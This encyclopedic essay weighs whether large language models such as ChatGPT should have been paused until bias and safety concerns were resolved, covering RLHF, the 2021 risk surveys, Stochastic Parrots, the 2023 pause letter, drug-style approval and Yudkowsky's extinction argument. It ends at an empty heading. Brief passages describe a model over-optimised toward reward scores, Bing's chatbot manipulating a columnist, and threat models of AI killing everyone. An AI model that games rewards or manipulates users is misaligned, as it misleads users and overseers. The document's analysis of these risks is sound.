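# Should Large Language Models Have Been Held Back Until Concerns About Bias and Safety Were Resolved?

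## What was released, what was feared, and what a pause could have meant

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In 2019 they were research systems that few people outside the field had used. By the end of 2023 one of them, ChatGPT, had about 100 million users a week, and its developer, the American company OpenAI, had publicly admitted that it invented facts and sometimes showed bias. People have argued ever since about whether developers should have waited. Some critics wanted the known harms fixed before any release, while others wanted a temporary halt to building stronger models. OpenAI argued that releasing models in steps would help it find and correct the remaining faults.

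### How the models are made

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that encode nothing useful. Developers train it by having it predict each next word in an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), which summarizes a workshop held in October 2020 by researchers from OpenAI and universities including Stanford.

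This training favours likely sentences, which can be false. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, gives a small example. If the training text contains only two sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", and both are true, the model may still assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". Stereotypes enter more directly, because a model that reproduces the patterns of human writing also reproduces its prejudices unless somebody intervenes.

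The main intervention is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 with about 40 hired contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. From these rankings the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. For each pair of answers, its training reduces the quantity

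−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the request, y₁ the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ the other one, r the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score climbs above its rival's. In the last step the language model produced answers to fresh requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the language model's parameters toward higher scores. The researchers added a penalty for straying far from the earlier version, because a model pushed too hard toward a score tends to end up with answers that score well and are no good.

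The method partly worked. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons at equal size, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. But a model trained on ratings learns only what the raters notice and like. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The researchers also prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

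OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, using conversations. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) warned of plausible but wrong answers and gave three reasons they were hard to fix. This stage of training had no source of truth to check against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Examples written by people mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the person writing the example knows.

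### From GPT-2 to a billion users

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It then released the model in four sizes over nine months, as Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a commercial service. The model stayed on the company's computers, and approved customers sent text in and got text back. OpenAI (2020) explained that it could not anticipate all the consequences and was therefore starting with a limited group.
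- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, a date given by HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*. It was free, and OpenAI described it as a research preview.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announced GPT-4, as the programmer Willison (2023) noted on his blog that day. The company had spent six months on making it safer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023).
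- 22 March 2023: a non-profit organisation published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.
- December 2026: ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

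ChatGPT's growth was fastest at the start. It drew a million sign-ups in five days and passed 100 million weekly users within a year, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). It passed 800 million in October 2025.

### The concerns on record before ChatGPT

Weidinger and colleagues completed their survey of the dangers in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They drew on earlier warnings, including the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and sorted 21 risks into six areas. They marked each risk as "observed" if it had already occurred, or "anticipated" if its likelihood still needed study. The last column of the table shows the number of each.

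| Risk area | An example on record by 2021 | Observed / anticipated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | In tests, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases | 4 / 0 |
| Information hazards (leaking or inferring sensitive facts) | The chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data | 1 / 2 |
| Misinformation | A medical chatbot built on GPT-3 endorsed suicide when doctors tested it with an invented patient | 3 / 0 |
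| Malicious uses | A student's blog post, written by GPT-3, reached the top of the forum Hacker News, and few readers noticed | 0 / 4 |
| Harms from human-like conversation | In an experiment, people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one | 1 / 2 |
| Automation, access and environment | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected fewer customer-service jobs by 2029 as automation spread | 2 / 2 |

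Researchers had already demonstrated all four kinds of discrimination and all three kinds of misinformation, so no developer in 2022 could claim to be surprised by bias or false output. The four malicious uses (disinformation, fraud, harmful code, and surveillance or censorship) were still forecasts. Participants in the 2020 workshop had disagreed about disinformation. Some thought human labour might remain the cheaper way to produce propaganda, while others thought automation was much more cost-effective.

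Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left benefits out of their survey, along with dangers that depended on capabilities several years away, including those in the literature on human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" in its letter. "Safety" in this debate therefore covers both nearer-term harms and more distant dangers, and in 2022 the evidence for the nearer-term harms was much more solid.

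### What there was to pause

A pause in research would have stopped laboratories from studying language models. OpenAI said in 2019 that the techniques were so fundamental that nobody could control research on them without slowing the whole field. Such a pause would also have stopped work on the models' faults, including InstructGPT.

A training pause, which the 2023 letter called for, is narrower because it stops the training of more powerful models but leaves existing ones in use. It may barely affect products that are about to be released. OpenAI says the model behind ChatGPT finished its main training in early 2022, so a ban that summer on training anything stronger would still have allowed the company to launch ChatGPT in November.

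Stopping that launch would have required a release pause, which keeps a model from the public while research on it continues. Such a pause can be partial. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site (ChatGPT), offered through a programming interface (GPT-3), downloadable, and fully open with all components published. The step to downloadable files matters most for a pause because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward. OpenAI gave this as a reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an interface, where it could cut off a customer who misused the model.

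Finally, a pause can apply to particular uses. The public could keep its chatbot while employers were barred from using the model to rank applicants, and hospitals from using it to advise patients. Amazon voluntarily did something similar with an older kind of program. Its engineers had built a tool to rank CVs, and Weidinger and colleagues recount that it marked down the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The engineers corrected for such terms, but the tool still disfavoured women, because the company's past hiring had done so and there was too little data on successful female applicants to retrain it. Amazon dropped the project. At the 2020 workshop, some participants also thought that developers should avoid certain uses of GPT-3 altogether, and the report by Tamkin and colleagues mentions a suicide hotline as a task far harder to do safely than simple pattern-matching in text.

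These pauses address different harms in the table. A ban on use in hiring protects job applicants but does nothing about fraud, since fraudsters will ignore it. A pause in training leaves a biased CV-ranking tool on the market. If someone favours "a pause" without saying which kind, it is unclear which harm they want to prevent.

### When a concern counts as resolved

"Resolved" is just as vague. It can mean that developers have eliminated a fault, reduced it below a stated limit, or measured it and told the public. The choice of meaning can determine whether a model should have been held back, as one of InstructGPT's results shows.

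Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 made up information in 41 percent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 percent. If "resolved" means eliminated, neither model was ready. Perhaps no model of this type ever would be, given the problem of Leila's cat, and then "wait until it is resolved" comes close to a permanent ban. If it means reduced below a set limit, the result depends on the limit chosen. A limit of 25 percent would have allowed the release of InstructGPT but not GPT-3, and a limit of 10 percent would have held back both. If it means measured and disclosed, both models met the standard on the day the paper appeared.

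Disclosure is the easiest of these tests to meet, but it can achieve little. InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 on two standard benchmarks for stereotyping. Publishing that result was honest and useful to other researchers, but it did nothing for people hurt by the stereotypes.

People commonly regulate risks they cannot remove by stating a limit, and this looks like the sensible middle course, but somebody has to set the limit. Solaiman observed in February 2023 that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. Weidinger and colleagues had already listed the difficulties: people disagree about what counts as toxic speech, a limit that is right today may be wrong in ten years, and medicine needs a stricter limit than entertainment. Limits on bias raise the same problem. A participant in the 2020 workshop pointed out that every dataset is biased in some way,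 so the task is to address harmful biases by some legal or moral criterion. Others there doubted that a company like OpenAI had the standing to choose that criterion for everyone.

Even a falling error rate is hard to interpret. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it and stop checking. Developers also often report progress in relative terms. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40 percent more likely to give factual answers. Readers can't tell from such figures whether a model meets a set limit unless they also know the earlier model's rate.

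### Judging then and judging now

A decision to release a model can be judged either by what the developer knew, or could have found out, at the time, or by how things turned out. The two judgments may differ, as when a driver runs a red light and hits nobody, or has an accident despite driving carefully.

Judging ChatGPT's release by the standard of the time means using only the evidence available by 30 November 2022. OpenAI then had the 2021 survey, its own figures on invented content and bias, and more than three years of experience with GPT-2 and GPT-3. It did not know that a million people would sign up within five days, but it knew that its knowledge had gaps, since it asked users to report problems "that we are not already aware of". One can ask, without knowing what happened later, whether it is reasonable to release a product in that state and have users help find its faults.

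Hindsight can show which of the ten anticipated risks came true, and so which warnings deserved more weight than they got, but it cannot by itself show that a decision was careless. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until 2024, so every figure for the benefits or harms of a delay is an estimate. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

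## The case for resolving the harms first

Critics thought a developer should show that a language model is safe for its purpose before offering it to the public, instead of using users as testers by asking them to report its faults. They based this view partly on research into how the models are made and partly on the rules that already govern medicines, aircraft and cars.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

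*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a very large collection of web text can fail to represent people in general, because each step of collecting it favours some groups over others. Young people and people in developed countries are online more. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users in 2016 were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, it trained a filter to pick out web pages resembling GPT-2's training text, which carried the old skew into the new model. The developers of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but also pages where LGBTQ people write about their own lives.

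Figures on who uses Reddit are only indirect evidence of what the text contains, but researchers had also examined GPT-2's training data and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

A model trained on such text picks up its associations. For instance, BERT, an earlier language model, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Bender and colleagues also expected models to amplify these patterns, because people would publish the output and later developers would collect it as training text. This amplification was still a prediction in 2021, though it was already well documented that models picked up associations from their training text.

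They also doubted that testing could find all the bias. Automated tools that score text for toxicity were themselves biased, and gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalized groups. Auditors also have to know in advance which groups to check, and most started from the categories in American law. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof of safety before release, because an audit can miss a prejudice nobody thought to look for.

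People who read a fluent sentence assume that somebody meant something by it, and they work out what. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model means nothing by its sentences and only strings words together by probability, like a "stochastic parrot". They gave the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software rendered this in Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police, who took the mistranslation for the man's own words, arrested him.

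Finally, synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it", whereas a newspaper that prints a falsehood has an editor who is responsible. This problem doesn't depend on whether the models understand language, which researchers still dispute. Even a model with perfect understanding could defame someone, and the victim would need a person or a company to hold responsible.

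### What the paper asked for

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to plan before building. A project should set aside money for documenting its training data and collect only as much as it can document. Otherwise it ends up with a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document later, a problem they called documentation debt. They recommended choosing texts deliberately instead of taking whatever is easy to collect and filtering it afterward. They also recommended pre-mortems, a business exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backward to the causes. They also said teams should consult the people a model might affect, including those who would never use it.

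They considered what people might lose through this caution. Larger models had helped to improve speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people. They answered that researchers could look for other ways to improve captions or, if large models proved essential, keep them for that purpose and limit the harm from the text they generate.

The paper does not propose a moratorium, or a date or model size at which work should stop, but in one respect its argument requires more than a pause. If a dataset is already too large to document, holding the finished model back for a year does not help. By this reasoning, to fix GPT-3, OpenAI would have had to start again with less text and better records, which would probably have produced a weaker model.

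Gebru and one of her co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's Ethical AI team together. In December 2020, before the paper appeared, the New York Times reported that Gebru said Google had fired her over it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, wrote in 2023 that Google had forced out both women because of the paper. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". The episode gave critics a reason to distrust safety reviews that a company runs on itself, since the reviewers depend on the company for their jobs, though it doesn't show whether the paper was right.

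### Why the authors rejected the pause letter

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) is a rebuttal to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which the four authors might have been expected to sign. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic text and images so that people can recognise them. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI development.

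Their main objection was that the letter's signatories worried about the wrong things. They traced its talk of "powerful digital minds" to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future and which they called dangerous. A halt to training would have left in place the harms they said were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands.

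Gebru and colleagues also thought the letter made one of these problems worse, because people who hear that chatbots are close to having minds will trust them more and may blame the machine for harm its makers caused. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to be accountable for their products' output. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work the companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering the models' output.

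Worries about today's risks and about larger dangers later are easier to combine than the statement suggests. In *Safeguarding AI*, a report from New York University's Stern School of Business, Barrett and Hendrix (2023) argued that rules for today's risks are also the best preparation for any larger danger later. A company that had to document its models and prove its claims about them would be easier to supervise, whichever danger turned out to matter.

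### Who has to prove what

Gebru and colleagues wrote that "the onus of creating tools that are safe to use" should fall on the companies that build and deploy them. This is a claim about who bears the burden of proof, which can decide the outcome when the evidence is thin. Ten of the 21 risks in Weidinger and colleagues' survey were still forecasts. Those ten would not be grounds for holding a model back if critics had to prove harm first, but all 21 would be if developers had to prove safety.

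There are good reasons to put the burden on developers. They know the most about their models and can withhold what they know. OpenAI, for example, declined to publish GPT-4's training data or methods, citing competition and safety. The alternative is to let companies release products and punish them for the damage. According to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do*, this leaves the work to people with few resources, victims may need a public platform to get any attention, and enforcement often comes too late to put things right.

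Requiring evidence before sale also gives companies a reason to study their products. Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), has pointed out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, so companies pay for the research needed to win approval. If the same is true of language models, the lack of knowledge needed to test them properly is partly a result of letting developers sell them untested.

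However, the burden of proof has to be one that somebody could meet. Nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, and drug regulators don't require it. They ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a particular use. Critics who wanted the same standard for language models therefore had to say which use they meant.

### Recalls, aircraft and medicines

Barrett and Hendrix wanted companies to withhold generative AI until it was "proven safe and effective" for its intended use. They pointed out that drug companies test for years before they ask for approval, and that nobody tests a new aircraft design with passengers on board. They wanted monitoring after release, with the option of withdrawing a model, to supplement laboratory testing. They also thought that a developer who could not reliably filter out harmful content should not offer the model to the public.

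Their main example was Microsoft's Bing search engine, to which the company added an OpenAI model in February 2023. Bing insisted to early users that the year was 2022, and it told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. A Microsoft vice president explained that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab." The example supports Barrett and Hendrix only in part. A routine test should have caught the wrong year, but laboratory testers might well have missed the behaviour the columnist saw, which Microsoft said took very deliberate prompting. The company also said it had corrected that behaviour within 24 hours.

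In October 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which called for testing before deployment and said that the result might be a decision not to deploy. The blueprint was not binding, but it shows that critics did not invent the product-safety standard in hindsight.

By April 2023 companies had released products built on large language models, and *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023) argued for recalling them immediately. Sutcliffe compared this with Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars over a sticking accelerator pedal, which cost $3.2 billion. She wrote that three companies could easily take down software that was not yet making them money, though OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. She wanted the products to return only after citizens' groups, academics, regulators and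 companies had agreed on what was acceptable.

Sutcliffe was right that a developer can switch off a hosted chatbot much more easily than a carmaker can retrieve millions of cars. But a carmaker recalls a car to fix a known defect and then returns it. No developer in 2023 had a version of its model that did not invent facts, so the recall had no obvious end. It also would not have reached models people had already downloaded. Experience with drug regulation also favours checking before sale, since the AI Now Institute found that the FDA's power drops considerably once a product is on the market.

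The idea of an "FDA for AI" has been around since 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, took it up in October 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) quotes him as saying that a drug company must do around a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least that requirement. No American federal law yet requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal dated 4 December 2026.

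### What a chatbot lacks that a drug has

A drug company applies to sell a drug for a stated condition. It agrees with the FDA in advance on an end point, the outcome that will count as evidence that the drug works. For a blood-pressure pill, this would be a fall in blood pressure. If the trial doesn't show that outcome, everyone will know that it has failed.

Unlike a drug, ChatGPT had no specific stated use, and anyone could talk to it about anything. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) called the safety of such models "intractable" to evaluate because they have so many possible applications, each with its own risks.

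Some simple statistics show why the stated use matters so much. Suppose a model will answer one kind of question, and testers draw a random sample of n questions from those it will actually face. If every answer is acceptable, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p as long as

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which works out at n of roughly 3/p. To show that a model fails less than once in a thousand times, they need about 3,000 faultless answers. That is laborious but feasible. The calculation depends, though, on the sample resembling real use. Before a general chatbot's release nobody knows what people will ask it, so there is nothing to draw the sample from, and 3,000 good answers about tax say nothing about medicines.

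Training a model to do what people want does not fill this gap. Khlaaf distinguishes whether a system meets its makers' intentions from whether it harms anyone, which AI developers often confuse. Engineers have to check for harm even when a system works exactly as intended. A CV-ranking program could follow an employer's instructions perfectly and still discriminate. The drug comparison is loose here too, because the applicant, unlike a patient who takes a pill, never chose the program.

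Someone who wants proof first can argue that a model's lack of a defined purpose is a reason to withhold it. A company that could not say what its pill was for would get no licence, and nobody would call that a flaw in the licensing system. On this view, the developers created the difficulty by selling something without a purpose, and should not benefit from it. Gebru drew that conclusion in a later paper with Émile Torres. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they argued that nobody can build a system for safety if its applications are undefined.

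The reply is that we let companies sell other general-purpose products, such as computers and printing presses, without showing that they are safe for everything people might do with them. The law deals with the fraudster who uses them. A chatbot falls between the pill and the press, because the user chooses the question but the model composes the answer, and its maker's decisions about training affect that answer. The comparison with the press is therefore fair when a user sets out to write scam messages, but poor when a user asks an honest question and gets a false or bigoted answer.

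### Approval use by use

A particular product built on a general model can have a trial even if the model itself cannot. Khlaaf proposed borrowing a tool from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. This might be motorways in dry weather for a car, or summarising discharge letters in one hospital, for doctors who will check them, for a language model. Testers can then look for dangers inside those limits and for ways the system might stray outside them.

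Regulators already work this way in medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approving frontier models, notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), has made the related engineering argument that AI is one component of a system, and the system as a whole has to be safe. For example, a bank could use a model that sometimes invents facts if another program checked every figure before a customer saw it.

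In 2022 this would have meant pausing particular uses, such as hiring and medical advice, until there was evidence to support them. It is the most workable form of the case for resolving harms first, but it is weak on general chatbots, which started the argument, because people can ask them medical questions whether or not anyone has approved them for medicine. A regulator could treat every foreseeable use as an intended one, but that would again require an impossible trial of all of them. It could instead accept a warning label, which many users would ignore.

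The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper, proposed two stages of approval. A regulator would have to approve a general model before anyone could market it, with the burden of proof on the developer. Existing agencies would then approve risky uses in their own fields. The institute admitted that the FDA's methods suit narrow products and might miss a general model's unexpected abilities. It also warned that the cost of compliance could favour the largest companies. The AI Now Institute was more doubtful about the first stage, because a regulator would have to identify in advance every harm a general model might do. Other critics reject both stages, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

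The AI Now Institute's minimum condition, even for single uses, was that developers document the underlying model, including its training data. Without that documentation, nobody could properly evaluate the products built on the model. A hospital, for example, cannot tell whether a model has learned from patients like its own without knowing what data it was trained on. Bender and colleagues had asked for such records in 2021 and warned that they were hard to produce once the data had been collected.

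## The case for a temporary halt

An approval system like the one for medicines would have taken years to set up, but companies could pause training at once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked them to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly.

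### What the six months were for

During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the rules was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing models more accurate and easier to understand. Developers would also help governments set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, mark synthetic content, make companies liable for harm, and pay for safety research.

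The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that all this would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. They hoped a pause would get rival companies to coordinate and push politicians to act. As a precedent they cited research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some of these experiments, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed which ones to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. But unlike those biologists, the AI companies already had products on the market and were competing for more customers.

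Another reason for a pause was that companies were replacing their models faster than outsiders could study them. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI, wrote that he couldn't see the point of a six-month pause until a colleague explained why he had signed the letter calling for one. The colleague said that academics had begun writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, that GPT-4 had made the work obsolete, and that they expected GPT-5 to do the same. If outsiders never finish studying a model before its successor arrives, the public has to rely mostly on the developer's word about how safe the current one is.

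### Why people signed

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and most signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed it. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails, mostly to the earliest signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of them had much hope, when they signed, that the pause would happen. One had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost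 every line" but valued a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

Their worries differed just as much. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 percent chance of AI wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build it. Vardi thought doomsday was a distraction from present dangers such as phishing emails and lost jobs. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about how companies treated the low-paid workers who filter disturbing content, and he wanted regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious.

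The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may not be typical. Still, it suggests that the long list of names is good evidence that many experts thought the companies were moving too fast, but not that they saw halting training as the remedy.

### Stopping release instead of training

A month before the letter, Rempel Garner, a Canadian politician, and Marcus, an American psychologist, had proposed a different kind of pause in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* They wanted governments to consider pausing large-scale release, meaning the rapid rollout of open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, while letting research continue under safety rules. As with a new drug, a company would try its model on a small group and move to larger ones only when a regulator was satisfied with the evidence.

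They wrote just after Microsoft formally launched its Bing chatbot, and pointed out that people had seen disturbing behaviour from it months earlier. This makes their case stronger than a plain call for more laboratory testing, because small-scale use had apparently revealed the fault and nobody outside Microsoft had the power to stop the formal launch.

Under such a rule in November 2022, OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT and tried it on a few thousand volunteers, but not opened it to everyone. Some signatories of the letter would also have preferred limits on access. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that very large models need not be open to the public. Phillip Isola of MIT said he would be more comfortable if development took place only in research, though he found the two hard to separate.

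The proposal was vague about when the pause would end. Rempel Garner and Marcus wanted it to last until there was an effective framework for ensuring safety, but they did not specify a test that a chatbot would have to pass. Without something like a drug trial's end point, a regulator could keep a chatbot in small trials forever, or approve it after one. The proposal would also have let companies keep training stronger models in private, which was what the letter's organisers most wanted to stop.

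In *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, from the news site Axios, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said China's existing approval requirement for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases if they wanted to.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, did not sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that the moratorium would be better than none but that the letter understated the danger. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the models of 2023. He roughly estimated that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half that long, or some 30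 years. He argued that researchers could not learn from a failure here, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

He therefore wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. He also wanted them to lower the cap as training methods improved, and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

Aaronson found Yudkowsky's position more consistent than the letter. Yudkowsky could say when training might resume, which was when researchers understood their systems well enough to explain mathematically why those systems would do no harm. But Aaronson saw too many gaps in the account of how training GPT-5 would lead to the death of everyone on Earth. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and no such disaster followed, though this does not refute Yudkowsky, because his prediction was about AI that surpasses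 human intelligence.

His argument does not support a halt over bias. The claim that there is no second chance does not apply, because people who discover that a chatbot is prejudiced are still alive to correct it. Someone who has lost a job or a loan because of a biased model may be harmed permanently, but that is a reason to control how companies use models, and it does not require halting training for decades.

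### Objections to the letter

Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers accepted the amount of computation used in training as a good proxy, so the pause could apply above some threshold. Computation is measurable, but a company could improve a model considerably without going near the threshold. OpenAI's contractors, for example, had preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

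Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He was right that it specified no tests or dangerous abilities to look for. The organisers wanted experts and companies to work out the safety rules during the pause, but a company still has to know what it is agreeing to stop. Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in May 2023 he told the US Senate that it had no plans to do so in the next six months. Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, called this ironic, because GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter would have paused. OpenAI could apparently have agreed to the halt with little change to its plans.

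Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, had a different reason for not signing. She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that she thought the letter would feed exaggerated beliefs about AI. To support the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cited a paper by Microsoft researchers on GPT-4, but outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they had neither the version tested nor its training data. The institute replied that it might be wrong about how far AI would go, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Models have since become far more capable, which weakens the charge of exaggeration, but Mitchell's complaint that outsiders could not check the evidence is still fair.

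Others feared that a pause would help competitors. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Henry Kautz predicted that a government moratorium would last for years while China kept going. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, commenting on Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, worried that the developers most likely to heed the letter were the careful ones, whom he would rather have in the lead than the careless. The letter answers Sepielli's worry on paper, since it asks all the main developers to halt, with governments stepping in if necessary. The institute answered worries like Kautz's by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

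That answer is hard to reconcile with what the institute said about the length of the pause. Another commenter at Daily Nous thought the letter's programme would take "6 years, not 6 months", and the organisers had admitted that six months was not enough. A pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up would have ended before most of the work of building the new institutions was done. The letter asked for "at least" six months and set no condition for resuming, so it did not answer Aaronson's question of when training could safely restart. Six months made more sense as a way to start negotiations.

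### Bias in the models already on sale

The Future of Life Institute said it was not asking anyone to stop using existing systems, so biased models already on the market would have stayed there. In its answers to critics, the institute named discrimination and bias among the harms that concerned it, but the main text of its letter mentions neither. The subject enters the letter only through footnotes, which cite the Stochastic Parrots paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and a survey by Weidinger and colleagues as evidence of risk. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the letter, and according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), four experts whose work the letter cited expressed concern.

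A pause could still have helped indirectly. Companies might have moved engineers from building the next model to correcting the current one, though the letter would not have obliged them to work on bias. Outside researchers would have had six more months to test GPT-4 before a stronger model replaced it. But they would still have lacked its training data, and Marcus argued that nobody can know what biases a widely used model will spread without knowing what is in that data. A law requiring disclosure would have helped researchers more than a pause, and legislators could have passed one while training continued.

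Aaronson raised the possibility that a halt might do harm. He asked whether people who called GPT-4 dangerous because it was too stupid should want a smarter GPT-5 as soon as possible. This argument has some force for invented facts, since a pause keeps the less accurate model in use for longer. It is weaker for prejudice, because a model can get better at answering questions without becoming fairer.

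### What the organisers claimed afterward

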